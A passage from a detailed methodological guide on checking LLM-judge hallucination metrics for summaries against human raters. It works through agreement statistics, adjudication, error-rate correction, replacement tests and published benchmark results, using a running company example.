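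### Why raters disagree

A low coefficient doesn't reveal its cause. James lists unclear instructions, insufficient training and subjectivity as possible reasons, and each needs a different response. As in the pilot, the company can review the disputed summaries, here 20 of them, and sort them by cause:

| Cause | What the review finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | One rater missed or misread a line and changes the verdict on seeing it | Correct the label, and give that rater more time or practice if it happens often |
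| Vague guideline | Both raters found the same lines but applied different rules | Add a rule or an example, and recheck every summary it affects |
| Defensible difference | Both applied the same rule to the same lines and still differ | Keep both votes, mark the summary "borderline", and use a tie-break rule chosen in advance |

The direction of the disputes is another clue to their cause. Random slips should go both ways, as they do in the running example. If rater A had failed 30 summaries and rater B only 10, it would be more likely that A was reading a rule more strictly than B.

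Suppose the text of a warehouse report gives the share of late deliveries as 6%, but a table in the same report gives 7%. One rater passes a summary that uses either figure, and another fails any summary that doesn't mention the conflict. The guideline has no rule for sources that contradict themselves, so rating more carefully won't resolve the disagreement. Once the team adds a rule, it also has to recheck the summaries the raters agreed on, because both raters may have used a reading that the new rule rejects. Otherwise some reference labels will follow the old guideline and others the new one.

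Smaller, more concrete questions can also reduce vagueness. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) had crowd workers check whether summaries contained particular small units of content, and reports an alpha of about 0.75, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. The tasks were different, so the smaller units don't explain the whole gap, but the result supports having raters check individual claims.

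The team should be cautious about trying to resolve disagreements where each rater's judgement is defensible. It can settle a single case, such as the Leeds sentence about late deliveries falling after the new scanners arrived, but new cases will keep appearing. Pressing raters to agree on all of them mostly teaches them to guess what the team leader would say. It is better to report the main results both with and without the borderline summaries.

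### Rating the same summaries twice

A rater can also disagree with their own earlier rating. To measure this, the team has each rater score some of the same summaries again after a few weeks, mixed with new ones. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, compared each reader's first and second readings and also compared readings between readers. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such repeat ratings by human raters in existing benchmarks for generated text, and recommend collecting them.

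Having raters rate the same summaries twice helps separate slips from lasting differences. Suppose a rater has a settled view of every summary but departs from it at random 5% of the time. This rater would repeat only about 90% of the verdicts on the second pass, because a slip can happen on either pass. Two raters with the same settled views and the same slip rate would also agree about 90% of the time. So if self-agreement and agreement between raters are both 90%, slips alone could explain the disagreements. If each rater repeats 98% of the verdicts but the two agree on only 90%, most of the disagreements come from a vague rule or a real difference of opinion.

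Like the screening test, the repeated set needs plenty of bad summaries. Raters who remember a summary may repeat their earlier rating, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

### Settling the reference label

Each disputed summary still needs a final verdict. A *majority vote* is quick and works well against random mistakes, but it doesn't take the raters' reasons into account. Two raters who overlook a line in the source that contradicts the summary will outvote a third who finds it. In *adjudication*, someone examines the disputed summary and the evidence and decides.

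Suppose two raters from the earlier example, who each miss 20% of bad summaries, work independently. Both will catch 64% of the bad summaries, only one will catch another 32%, and both will miss 4%. If a third rater of the same quality breaks the ties, the final labels will miss about 10% of the bad summaries. An adjudicator who always recognised valid evidence would reduce that to the 4% that both raters missed, which neither method can correct. Real adjudicators make mistakes too, but checking a line that someone has already found is much easier than searching a 300-page report for it.

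The adjudicator should preferably be someone who did not rate the summary. They should see both raters' line numbers and reasons, but not their names or the metric's verdict. If the two raters settle disputes between themselves, they should write down their reasons before they talk, so that seniority or confidence doesn't decide the label. The spreadsheet should list the reason for each final label next to the original verdicts.

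Agreement has to be calculated from the raters' original verdicts. Once the company's raters have settled all 20 disputes, they will agree on all 200 summaries and kappa will be 1, however badly they agreed at the start, so it will show only that they finished their discussion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* follows the right order. Two people judged each item independently, and the researchers calculated agreement before the pair settled their differences by consensus.

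The discussion may well improve the labels, so the raters' agreement beforehand can understate how reliable the final labels are. Measuring that reliability directly requires a second pair of raters to repeat the whole process, including adjudication, on some of the same summaries. The team can then compare the two sets of final labels to see how often a summary's label depends on who rated it. James describes a similar idea, "k-rater reliability", for labels that combine several people's ratings. Even 50 summaries would be useful if about half had failed the first time, but the team should then report agreement on passes and fails separately.

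## Comparing the metric with the raters and correcting its pass rate

The company now has a reference label for each of its 200 summaries. Both raters had failed 10 of them, and the adjudicator upheld 10 of the 20 disputed fails, which leaves 20 fails and 180 passes. The company's LLM judge fails 14 of the 20 bad summaries and 18 of the 180 sound ones:

| | Metric: fail | Metric: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
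| **Raters: fail** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Raters: pass** | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| **Total** | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The usual statistics all come from these four counts:

| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 14 ÷ 20 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 162 ÷ 180 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | (14 + 162) ÷ 200 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.70 + 0.90) ÷ 2 | 0.80 |
| Precision for fails | 14 ÷ 32 | 0.44 |
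| F1 for fails | 2 × 14 ÷ (20 + 32) | 0.54 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.88 − 0.772) ÷ (1 − 0.772) | 0.47 |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures. A metric that passed every summary would have an accuracy of 0.90, higher than this judge's, but would never catch a bad summary. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50 and its kappa would be 0.

Precision matters to anyone who has to recheck the flagged summaries, because 18 of the 32 are false alarms. It depends heavily on how common failures are. If only 2% of summaries were bad, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 0.125, so seven out of eight flags would be false alarms. If the company instead withholds every summary the metric fails, the share of bad summaries among those employees see falls from 10% to 3.6% (6 of 168), but employees lose 18 sound summaries in every 200.

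The 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.85 for sensitivity (14 in 20), 0.85 to 0.94 for specificity, and 0.28 to 0.61 for precision.

Papers differ on which verdict they call "positive", which changes the meaning of sensitivity and specificity. Here a fail is positive, because the metric is meant to find bad summaries. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct answer as positive, so in its terms the 0.90 in this table is sensitivity and the 0.70 is specificity. F1 also depends on this choice. It is 0.54 for fails and 0.93 for passes, so a paper that reports only "F1 = 0.93" may be describing a metric that misses nearly a third of the bad summaries.

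### Choosing a cut-off

A judge that outputs pass or fail has one sensitivity and one specificity. A metric that outputs a score, such as a textual entailment model, has a different pair for every cut-off. Suppose such a metric scores the same 200 summaries from 0 to 1, and the company fails everything below the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Bad summaries failed | Sound summaries failed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
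|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 180 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 18 of 20 | 63 of 180 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The lowest cut-off, 0.5, has the best accuracy but misses 12 of the 20 bad summaries. It makes more sense to compare the cut-offs by weighting each mistake by how serious it is. If letting a bad summary through is as serious as withholding five sound ones, the mistakes at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are equivalent to withholding 64, 48 and 73 sound summaries, so 0.7 is the best. The company should move to 0.9 only if letting a bad summary through is more serious than withholding about 11 sound ones, and to 0.5 only if it is less serious than withholding about two.

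Some papers choose the cut-off with the highest *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect metric has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality has a J of 0. J is 0.38, 0.60 and 0.55 at the three cut-offs, so this method also selects 0.7. But J gives the two rates equal weight, and there are nine times as many sound summaries as bad ones. Using J here therefore treats missing one bad summary as being as serious as wrongly failing nine sound ones, and the company may not agree with that weighting.

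An LLM judge can also produce a score, for example if the company runs it ten times and counts the fails. Either way, the company should choose the cut-off using its tuning summaries.

### Correlation by system and by summary

Much of the research on summary metrics reports correlations instead of sensitivity and specificity. These studies have several systems summarise the same documents, and there are two main ways to correlate the results, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define as follows:

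- *System-level correlation*: average each system's metric scores and human ratings over all documents, then correlate the two sets of averages.
- *Summary-level correlation*: for each document, correlate the metric scores and human ratings of its summaries, then average these correlations over the documents.

The results can be very different. In this invented example, three systems each summarise three reports. Each cell gives the human rating from 1 to 5, then the metric's score:

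| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 / 0.9 | 5 / 0.6 | 5 / 0.9 | 5 / 0.8 |
| System B | 3 / 0.5 | 3 / 0.8 | 3 / 0.5 | 3 / 0.6 |
| System C | 1 / 0.6 | 1 / 0.2 | 1 / 0.7 | 1 / 0.5 |

The averages put the systems in the right order, so Kendall's tau is 1 at the system level. Within each report, the metric misorders one of the three pairs, so tau is 0.33 at the summary level. QAEval, which generates questions from a reference summary and looks for the answers in the new one, shows a similar gap. On data from a 2008 summarisation contest, it had higher system-level correlations than a fully manual scoring method, but on single summaries it did no better than other automatic metrics. In *Methods for Text Summarization Evaluation* (2022), Deutsch suggests that QAEval's question-answering step makes many mistakes that average out over enough questions.

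A high system-level correlation supports using a metric to choose between summarisers, provided it scores many documents. A high summary-level correlation supports using it to pick the best of several summaries of one document. Neither is enough for a metric that passes or fails summaries one at a time. If a metric scored every summary of a long report 0.3 too low, the order within each report and the summary-level correlation would stay the same, but a single cut-off would fail sound summaries of long reports. The company also can't calculate either correlation, because it has only one system and one summary per query.

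Some papers pool all the summaries and calculate a single correlation. That correlation also depends on whether the metric gives higher scores to summaries of documents that are easy to summarise, so it isn't comparable with a summary-level correlation.

**How uncertain the correlations are.** A system-level correlation on SummEval is computed from only 16 pairs of averages, one per system. For ROUGE-2, Deutsch and colleagues found a 95% interval for tau from −0.09 to 0.84. They calculate that ROUGE-2 could be misordering 9% to 54% of system pairs, though they doubt the true figure is at either extreme. On the 2008 contest data, with 58 systems, the interval for tau was 0.49 to 0.74.

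They calculated these intervals by resampling both the systems and the documents. Resampling only the documents, as a team might do when it cares about one fixed set of systems, gives intervals that are too narrow for new systems. To test this, they split each of three datasets in half, calculated a 95% interval on one half and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation on the other. The intervals from resampling only documents contained it just 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% for those from resampling both.

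Uncertainty matters just as much when a team compares two metrics. Suppose a second judge catches 16 of the company's 20 bad summaries, two more than the first, because it catches three that the first missed and misses one that the first caught. A *permutation test* randomly swaps the two judges' verdicts on each summary and counts how often a gap this large appears. Swapping changes the gap only on the four summaries where the judges disagree, and random swaps produce a gap of at least two, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. So the two extra catches are no evidence that the second judge is better. Deutsch and colleagues also recommend permutation tests for comparing correlations. In their simulation, Williams' test, which is popular in machine translation research, almost never detected that ROUGE-1 was better than a version of itself that read only a random part of each summary.

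**Ties.** The many versions of Kendall's tau treat tied scores differently. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. The second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that people considered equal. Yet tau-b, a common version, is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second, and some versions give the second a perfect 1.

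They propose counting the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly or correctly ties, which gives 0.93 and 0.60. Metrics with finely graded scores rarely produce exact ties, so the method also treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, set for each metric to give the best result.

Ties can also remove documents from a study. If every summary of a document has the same rating, or the metric gives them all the same score, the correlation for that document is undefined, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a leading translation metric into a few broad bands, its average correlation rose substantially because the hardest cases had become ties and were excluded.

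Pass/fail ratings produce mostly ties, which are a problem for correlations. In the company's sample, 82% of all possible pairs of summaries have the same reference label. The two-by-two table avoids this problem, and a team that has one gains little from adding a correlation.

### Comparing the metric with a human rater

Scoring the raters against the same reference labels can show whether a sensitivity of 0.70 is poor or as good as people manage. If the adjudicator upheld five of rater A's disputed fails and five of rater B's, each rater caught 15 of the 20 bad summaries and wrongly failed five sound ones, giving a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.97. The metric misses about as many bad summaries as a rater does but wrongly fails more than three times as many sound ones.

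This comparison favours the raters, because the labels came from their verdicts. If both raters overlooked an invented date, the label is "pass", and if the metric flags the date, its correct flag is counted as a false alarm. It would be fairer to have a third person rate the summaries independently, then compare that person's ratings and the metric's verdicts with the reference labels.

**The Alternative Annotator Test.** *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns the comparison into a formal test of whether a judge can replace a rater. It needs no reference labels, but it works best with at least three raters who have all rated the same 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

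1. Leave out one rater. For each summary, calculate the share of the remaining raters whose verdict the judge matches, and the share whose verdict the excluded rater matches.
2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the excluded rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's figure, because a judge costs less than a person. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
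4. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the reduced one.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

Suppose three experts rate 100 summaries, and the first step leaves out rater A. The judge and rater A give the same verdict on 90. Of the other ten, the judge is closer to the remaining raters on three, rater A is closer on five, and the remaining raters are split on two. The judge therefore does at least as well as rater A on 95 summaries, and rater A does at least as well as the judge on 97. Subtracting the allowance of 0.2 lowers rater A's score from 0.97 to 0.77, which is well below the judge's 0.95, so the judge beats rater A in this comparison.

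The study applied the test to ten datasets and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. No model passed on SummEval with a plain prompt. In repeated samples of 100 items, adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models beat more than half the raters on average, but asking for step-by-step reasoning did not. With an allowance below 0.05, nearly every judge failed on nearly every dataset, and with an allowance above 0.3, nearly every judge passed on most of them. Because the result depends so heavily on the allowance, a team has to justify its choice before it sees the results.

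The test has a more serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose each expert fails 10% of summaries and a judge passes all of them. The judge gives the same verdict as the excluded rater at least 90% of the time, so it can fall behind the rater by at most 10 percentage points, well within the allowance of 20. With 200 summaries, the judge would pass the test without catching any bad ones.

The study's own results include such a case, a small Mistral model that had the weakest correlation with SummEval's ratings of the six models, 0.12, but the best score on the test's measure for comparing judges. It passed the test only for consistency, where it gave the top score about as often as the human raters did, while the other models did so about 30% of the time. Giving rare labels more weight, as the study proposes, makes it much harder for a judge to pass this way. A team with few failures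 should also report sensitivity.

**AltRA-Test.** In many studies, different people rate different items, so no rater can be compared with the judge across the whole set. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, present a version for this situation. It needs at least three ratings per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. Each round of the test goes like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, and three of the human ratings for each.
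2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel.
3. Replace one rating of each item with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Allow for a small loss, equal to 10% of the gap between the all-human alpha and 1.

The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha, plus the allowance, is higher than the human panel's in at least 95% of rounds.

Because alpha corrects for chance, a judge that passes every summary is less likely to pass the test. Suppose three raters each fail 10% of summaries, and each pair agrees on 90%. Replacing one rater with that judge leaves raw agreement at 90% but lowers alpha from 0.44 to 0.20. The judge fails the test because this drop is larger than the allowed 0.06.

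Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated ratings with four possible labels. It accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters with 100 items, and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. With two labels, it accepted only 82% of the better judges at 200 items, so a pass/fail study needs a larger sample. They also had one real dataset with known correct answers, a set of photographs to classify. On that dataset, the method accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

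On 20 real datasets, the judges, which included recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The results depended more on the dataset than on the judge. On SummEval, replacing one rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, while replacing one with Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.28.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because the allowance grows as their agreement falls. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

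A judge that passes either test is about as good as another rater from the same pool, but the raters may not be good enough. Neither test can detect errors that both the raters and the judge overlook.

### Strictness and difficulty

The company's metric fails 32 summaries where the reference labels fail 20, so it is stricter than the raters. Psychologists and exam boards have long separated a rater's strictness from the quality of the work with a *many-facet Rasch model*. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one to SummEval's 1–5 ratings. For each step up the scale, from score *c* to *c* + 1, the model is:

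log (probability of *c* + 1 ÷ probability of *c*) = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − difficulty of the step

The fitted model predicts the rating each rater would give each summary. Cong and colleagues measured how far the actual ratings were from these predictions. A large gap means that raters found the summary hard to judge on that criterion for reasons other than its quality or their strictness.

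Fitting the model once to the human ratings and once to ratings from 17 small open-weight LLMs gave two sets of quality estimates with a rank correlation of 0.37. The correlation between the estimates of how hard each case was to judge was only 0.09. Using only the seven larger LLMs and the three human experts raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for difficulty at 0.09. The mismatch in difficulty was greatest for consistency with the source, where 75% of summaries counted as hard for the LLMs and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

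The largest of these LLMs had 14 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger judges. A large gap can also mean that the model fits badly. Still, the company shouldn't assume that its metric is reliable on summaries that its raters found easy. If people check only the summaries that look difficult to them, they could miss the ones the metric gets wrong.

Strictness is also easier to fix than difficulty telling good summaries from bad ones. The company can make the metric more lenient by moving its cut-off or rewording its prompt, but neither change will help the metric find the six bad summaries it missed. If strictness is the same from month to month, the company can leave the metric as it is and correct the total.

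### Correcting the fail rate

The metric fails 16% of the summaries in the sample, although only 10% are bad. Some of the 16% are bad summaries that it caught and the rest are false alarms:

observed fail rate = sensitivity × true fail rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true fail rate)

Solving this for the true fail rate gives:

true fail rate = (observed fail rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

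For the sample, the formula gives (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 10%, which necessarily matches the raters' figure. The formula becomes useful when the company runs the metric on summaries that nobody has rated. If the metric fails 13% of the following month's summaries, the estimate is 0.03 ÷ 0.60, or 5%. The metric's failure rate has fallen only from 16% to 13%, but the estimated share of bad summaries has halved.

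This metric would fail about 10% of summaries even from a flawless system. The raw fail rate is too high when the true rate is below 25% and too low when it is above. If the metric fails fewer than 10% of summaries, the formula gives a negative number. The company should then report zero and suspect that the specificity has changed or was underestimated.

The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. It divides by Youden's J, so errors in the observed pass rate are magnified more when the metric is weak. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points in the estimate when J is 0.60 and five points when J is 0.20.

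The company's sensitivity and specificity are estimates, so the corrected rate of 10% is uncertain. With specificity held at 0.90, the corrected rate is about 16% at the low end of the interval for sensitivity and 8% at the high end. Changing specificity instead, from 0.85 to 0.94, moves the corrected rate from about 1% to 15%. The second range is wider, even though specificity has the narrower interval, because nine in ten summaries are sound and a small change in the false alarm rate affects all of them.

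Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one interval. Written for fail rates, with *n* summaries scored by the metric, *m*₁ rated as bad and *m*₀ rated as sound, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *π*² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *π*)² × *C*(1 − *C*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*S* + *C* − 1)²

Here *q* is the observed fail rate, *π* is the corrected one, *S* is sensitivity and *C* is specificity. The full method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. If the metric fails 16% of 5,000 summaries, the 95% interval for the company's true fail rate is about 2% to 18%. Nearly 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity and only about 5% from the 5,000 summaries, so running the metric on more of them would barely narrow the interval.

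The company can shorten the interval by choosing how many bad and sound summaries to rate. Lee and colleagues suggest rating about ten of each in a pilot, then choosing the split based on the metric's error rates. For the company, the formula above gives the shortest interval with about 29 bad and 171 sound summaries out of 200, which is close to what a random sample provides. A team needs many more bad summaries to estimate sensitivity, but may not need them if it only wants the fail rate.

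**Using the human ratings directly.** For the month the sample comes from, the company could ignore the metric. Its raters failed 20 of 200 summaries, a fail rate of 10% with an interval of about 7% to 15%. Correcting the metric's verdicts on 5,000 summaries gives a much wider interval of 2% to 18%. Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which the corrected rate is more precise than human ratings alone, but this metric makes too many mistakes for that.

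*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. It starts from the human fail rate and uses the metric only to adjust for an unlucky sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a version called PPI++, which for fail rates is:

estimate = human fail rate in the sample + *λ* × (metric's fail rate in the log − metric's fail rate in the sample)

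The weight *λ* depends on how closely the metric follows the raters, and a useless metric gets a weight near zero. For the company, it is about 0.4. If the metric fails 17% of the summaries in the whole log but 16% of those in the sample, the sampled summaries were probably slightly better than the log as a whole, and the estimate rises from 10% to 10.4%. By the formula for effective labels given earlier, this estimate is about as precise as one from 260 ratings alone, though the company collected only 200. The gain is small, but the company has already paid for the ratings and can run the metric at little cost.

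Prediction-powered inference needs human ratings of the material being evaluated. Rogan and Gladen's formula can use error rates from an earlier study, so the company could apply it every month without new ratings. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains unbiased even if the share of bad summaries changes, whereas other corrections do not. The formula is unbiased only if the metric's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the summary is bad.

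Fiedler warns that this assumption is most dangerous when a team compares two systems. Suppose the company's new version fails 7% of the time, down from 10%. The new version paraphrases more, and the metric wrongly flags some of the paraphrases as errors, so its specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The metric then fails about 19% of the new summaries. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a fail rate of about 15%, so the company rejects the new version even though it is better.

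The same reversal happened with real data. Fiedler had LLM judges mark two models' answers to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions, which have known correct answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers but 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. A corrected comparison that used one set of error rates for both models put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction gave results further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++ did better because it used separate human labels for each model.

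Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, each with an interval. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the correction should not use the same error rates for both systems. An interval that includes zero does not show that the error rates are the same. In the invented example, J falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, which a sample of 200 summaries per version would probably not detect. J would also stay the same if sensitivity rose by as much as specificity fell, but a correction using shared error rates would still be wrong, so the company should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

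Rating a random sample of summaries from each new version avoids the assumption, and the company can use PPI++ to get a more precise estimate from those ratings. Between versions, it can reuse the old error rates to track the monthly fail rate, as long as the queries, the reports and the judge's model stay much the same. A sudden rise in the corrected rate is a reason to have people rate a few dozen of the latest summaries before blaming the summariser.

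## How far current metrics have matched human ratings

Published scores for hallucination metrics range from little better than guessing to about as good as a human rater. Much of that variation comes from which summaries a study used and how it turned the raters' verdicts into labels. Scores also depend on the judge model, and many well-known comparisons tested models that are now two or more years old.

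### FaithBench and FaithJudge

The lowest well-known scores come from a benchmark of deliberately hard cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, ran five hallucination detectors, including judges based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on summaries of short passages by ten LLMs. They kept a passage only if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. Eleven raters, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked any doubtful wording and gave each mark one of three labels:

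- *unwanted*: the passage contradicts the content, or the content is neither supported nor true
- *benign*: the passage does not support the content, but it is true or sensible enough for a reader to accept
- *questionable*: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination

A summary with no marks counted as "consistent". When the raters worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones.

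Bao and colleagues tested 12 detectors, counting unwanted and questionable summaries as failures. The best detector, a GPT-4-Turbo judge, had a balanced accuracy of 57.65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its published scores imply that it caught about a fifth of the failures and passed about 95% of the other summaries.

These FaithBench results don't carry over to ordinary summaries. When five detectors split three to two, at least two must be wrong, so the detectors used to select such examples are bound to score poorly on them. GPT-4-Turbo was not one of those five, but it probably has trouble with the same sentences. All 12 detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so FaithBench's original scores are now out of date.

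A year later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported 84.0% on FaithBench with a method called FaithJudge. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the passage and the summary, plus the other nine summaries of the same passage with the human raters' marks and labels. Without those nine examples, o3-mini reached at most 68.8%. The examples also raised GPT-4o's score from 65.9% to 79.5%, but they did not improve that of the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

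The extra information is specific to each passage. If two LLMs misread the same line, the marks on one summary partly reveal how the other should be marked. That is fine for a leaderboard where new models keep summarising the same passages. But the company would first need people to mark several answers about each report, and marked answers about order numbers would not help much with a question about scanners.

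Tamber and colleagues also changed the labels, using the majority label instead of the worst label from any rater, and they left out the benign and questionable summaries. These changes probably account for several points of the improvement, since GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt scored 56.3% in the original study and 62.5% in theirs. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). It also passed 50 of the 84 benign ones, which would fail under the company's guideline because they add background from outside the source.

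### Judges from 2026

More recent models can match human labels fairly well, but high agreement can still hide missed failures. For example, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares two judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 130 outputs of a tool for probing a language model's goals. The humans accepted 122 and rejected eight.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | 96.2% | 93.8% |
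| Accepted, of the 122 that humans accepted | 119 | 121 |
| Rejected, of the 8 that humans rejected | 6 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.18 |

A judge that accepted everything would also have agreed with the humans 93.8% of the time. Eight failures are too few to measure either judge's sensitivity, with 95% intervals of 41% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% to 47% for GPT-5.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) has a larger sample. The researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness without seeing the judges' scores, and used them to tune a judge's prompt. They labelled another 108 texts for a separate check. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with their labels on both sets but was too expensive for the full study. Kimi's weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.71 on both sets. DeepSeek V4 Pro's kappa fell from 0.56 on the tuning texts to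 0.35 on the new ones. The researchers had used DeepSeek to tune the prompt, so the drop is probably due to overfitting.

Omar and colleagues got a good result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SummEval's older news summaries. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human reviewer on 10% to 14% of single sentences, depending on the benchmark. Neither study tested query-based summaries of long reports.

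### What the scores respond to

A metric can match human labels by measuring something that usually accompanies faithfulness, such as shared wording. In the hotel-highlights study, for example, a count of shared words matched the human labels almost as well as the best entailment model did.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) took summaries with known errors and compared how much metrics' scores changed when they corrected the error and when they made harmless edits, such as paraphrasing. Some metrics' scores changed more after the harmless edits. Adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of SummaC and three specially trained checkers by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error typically did. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural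 memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

All six metrics in the study also did worse on summaries that a simple classifier based only on surface features had misclassified. The researchers suggest that the metrics rely on superficial cues. Wrong human labels could explain part of the drop, because a mislabelled summary is likely to end up in the misclassified group and count against every metric.

The sixth metric, an LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini, hardly reacted to the empty phrases, but it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim. A summary that repeated the false claim should have scored higher than one that stated the truth, because the article supported only the false claim. The judge ranked the two summaries in the wrong order in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered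 articles. The rate is low, but a company report can easily conflict with a model's training data, for example after a change of supplier or policy.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found a similar dependence on wording in five metrics, including GPT-4-Turbo, across 11 datasets. In summaries, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the document. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when those claims shared few word pairs with it. A system that copies a sentence and changes one number could therefore score better than one that paraphrases correctly.

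Metrics can also fail when the evidence for a claim is spread across a long document. Those that can't process the whole document at once check each claim against one piece at a time and keep the best result. If a claim combines facts from pages 3 and 200, no single piece supports it. Godbole and Jia took a metric that could process whole documents and ran it on pieces of 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. Among claims whose wording came from more than one piece, over 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5%. The company's guideline allows conclusions drawn from several passages, so a metric that checks one piece at a time would wrongly fail some of the company's best summaries.

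Two metrics with similar accuracy may flag different claims. GPT-4-Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. But in five of 14 sets of claims, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one metric were flagged by both. A developer who studied only one metric's flags would see only some of the system's errors.

Godbole and Jia also tested the correction for fail rates from the previous section. They measured a metric's error rates on one summarisation system and applied them to five others. On news summaries, the average error in the estimated fail rate rose from 3.9 percentage points without correction to 15.3 with it. When they measured the error rates on the system with the fewest hallucinations, the average error reached 65.6 points, because that system produced too few failures. Choosing a cut-off that made the metric's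 fail rate match the raters' on the first system gave an average error of only 1.9 points. This supports Fiedler's warning against sharing error rates between systems.

### Long documents and newer summaries

*LLM-ReSum* compares 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings on seven datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau between the automatic scores and human ratings of accuracy for three of those datasets. BLEU is another word-overlap metric, originally developed for translation.

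| Metric | News (SummEval) | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.46 |
| SummaC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Majority of three LLM judges | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

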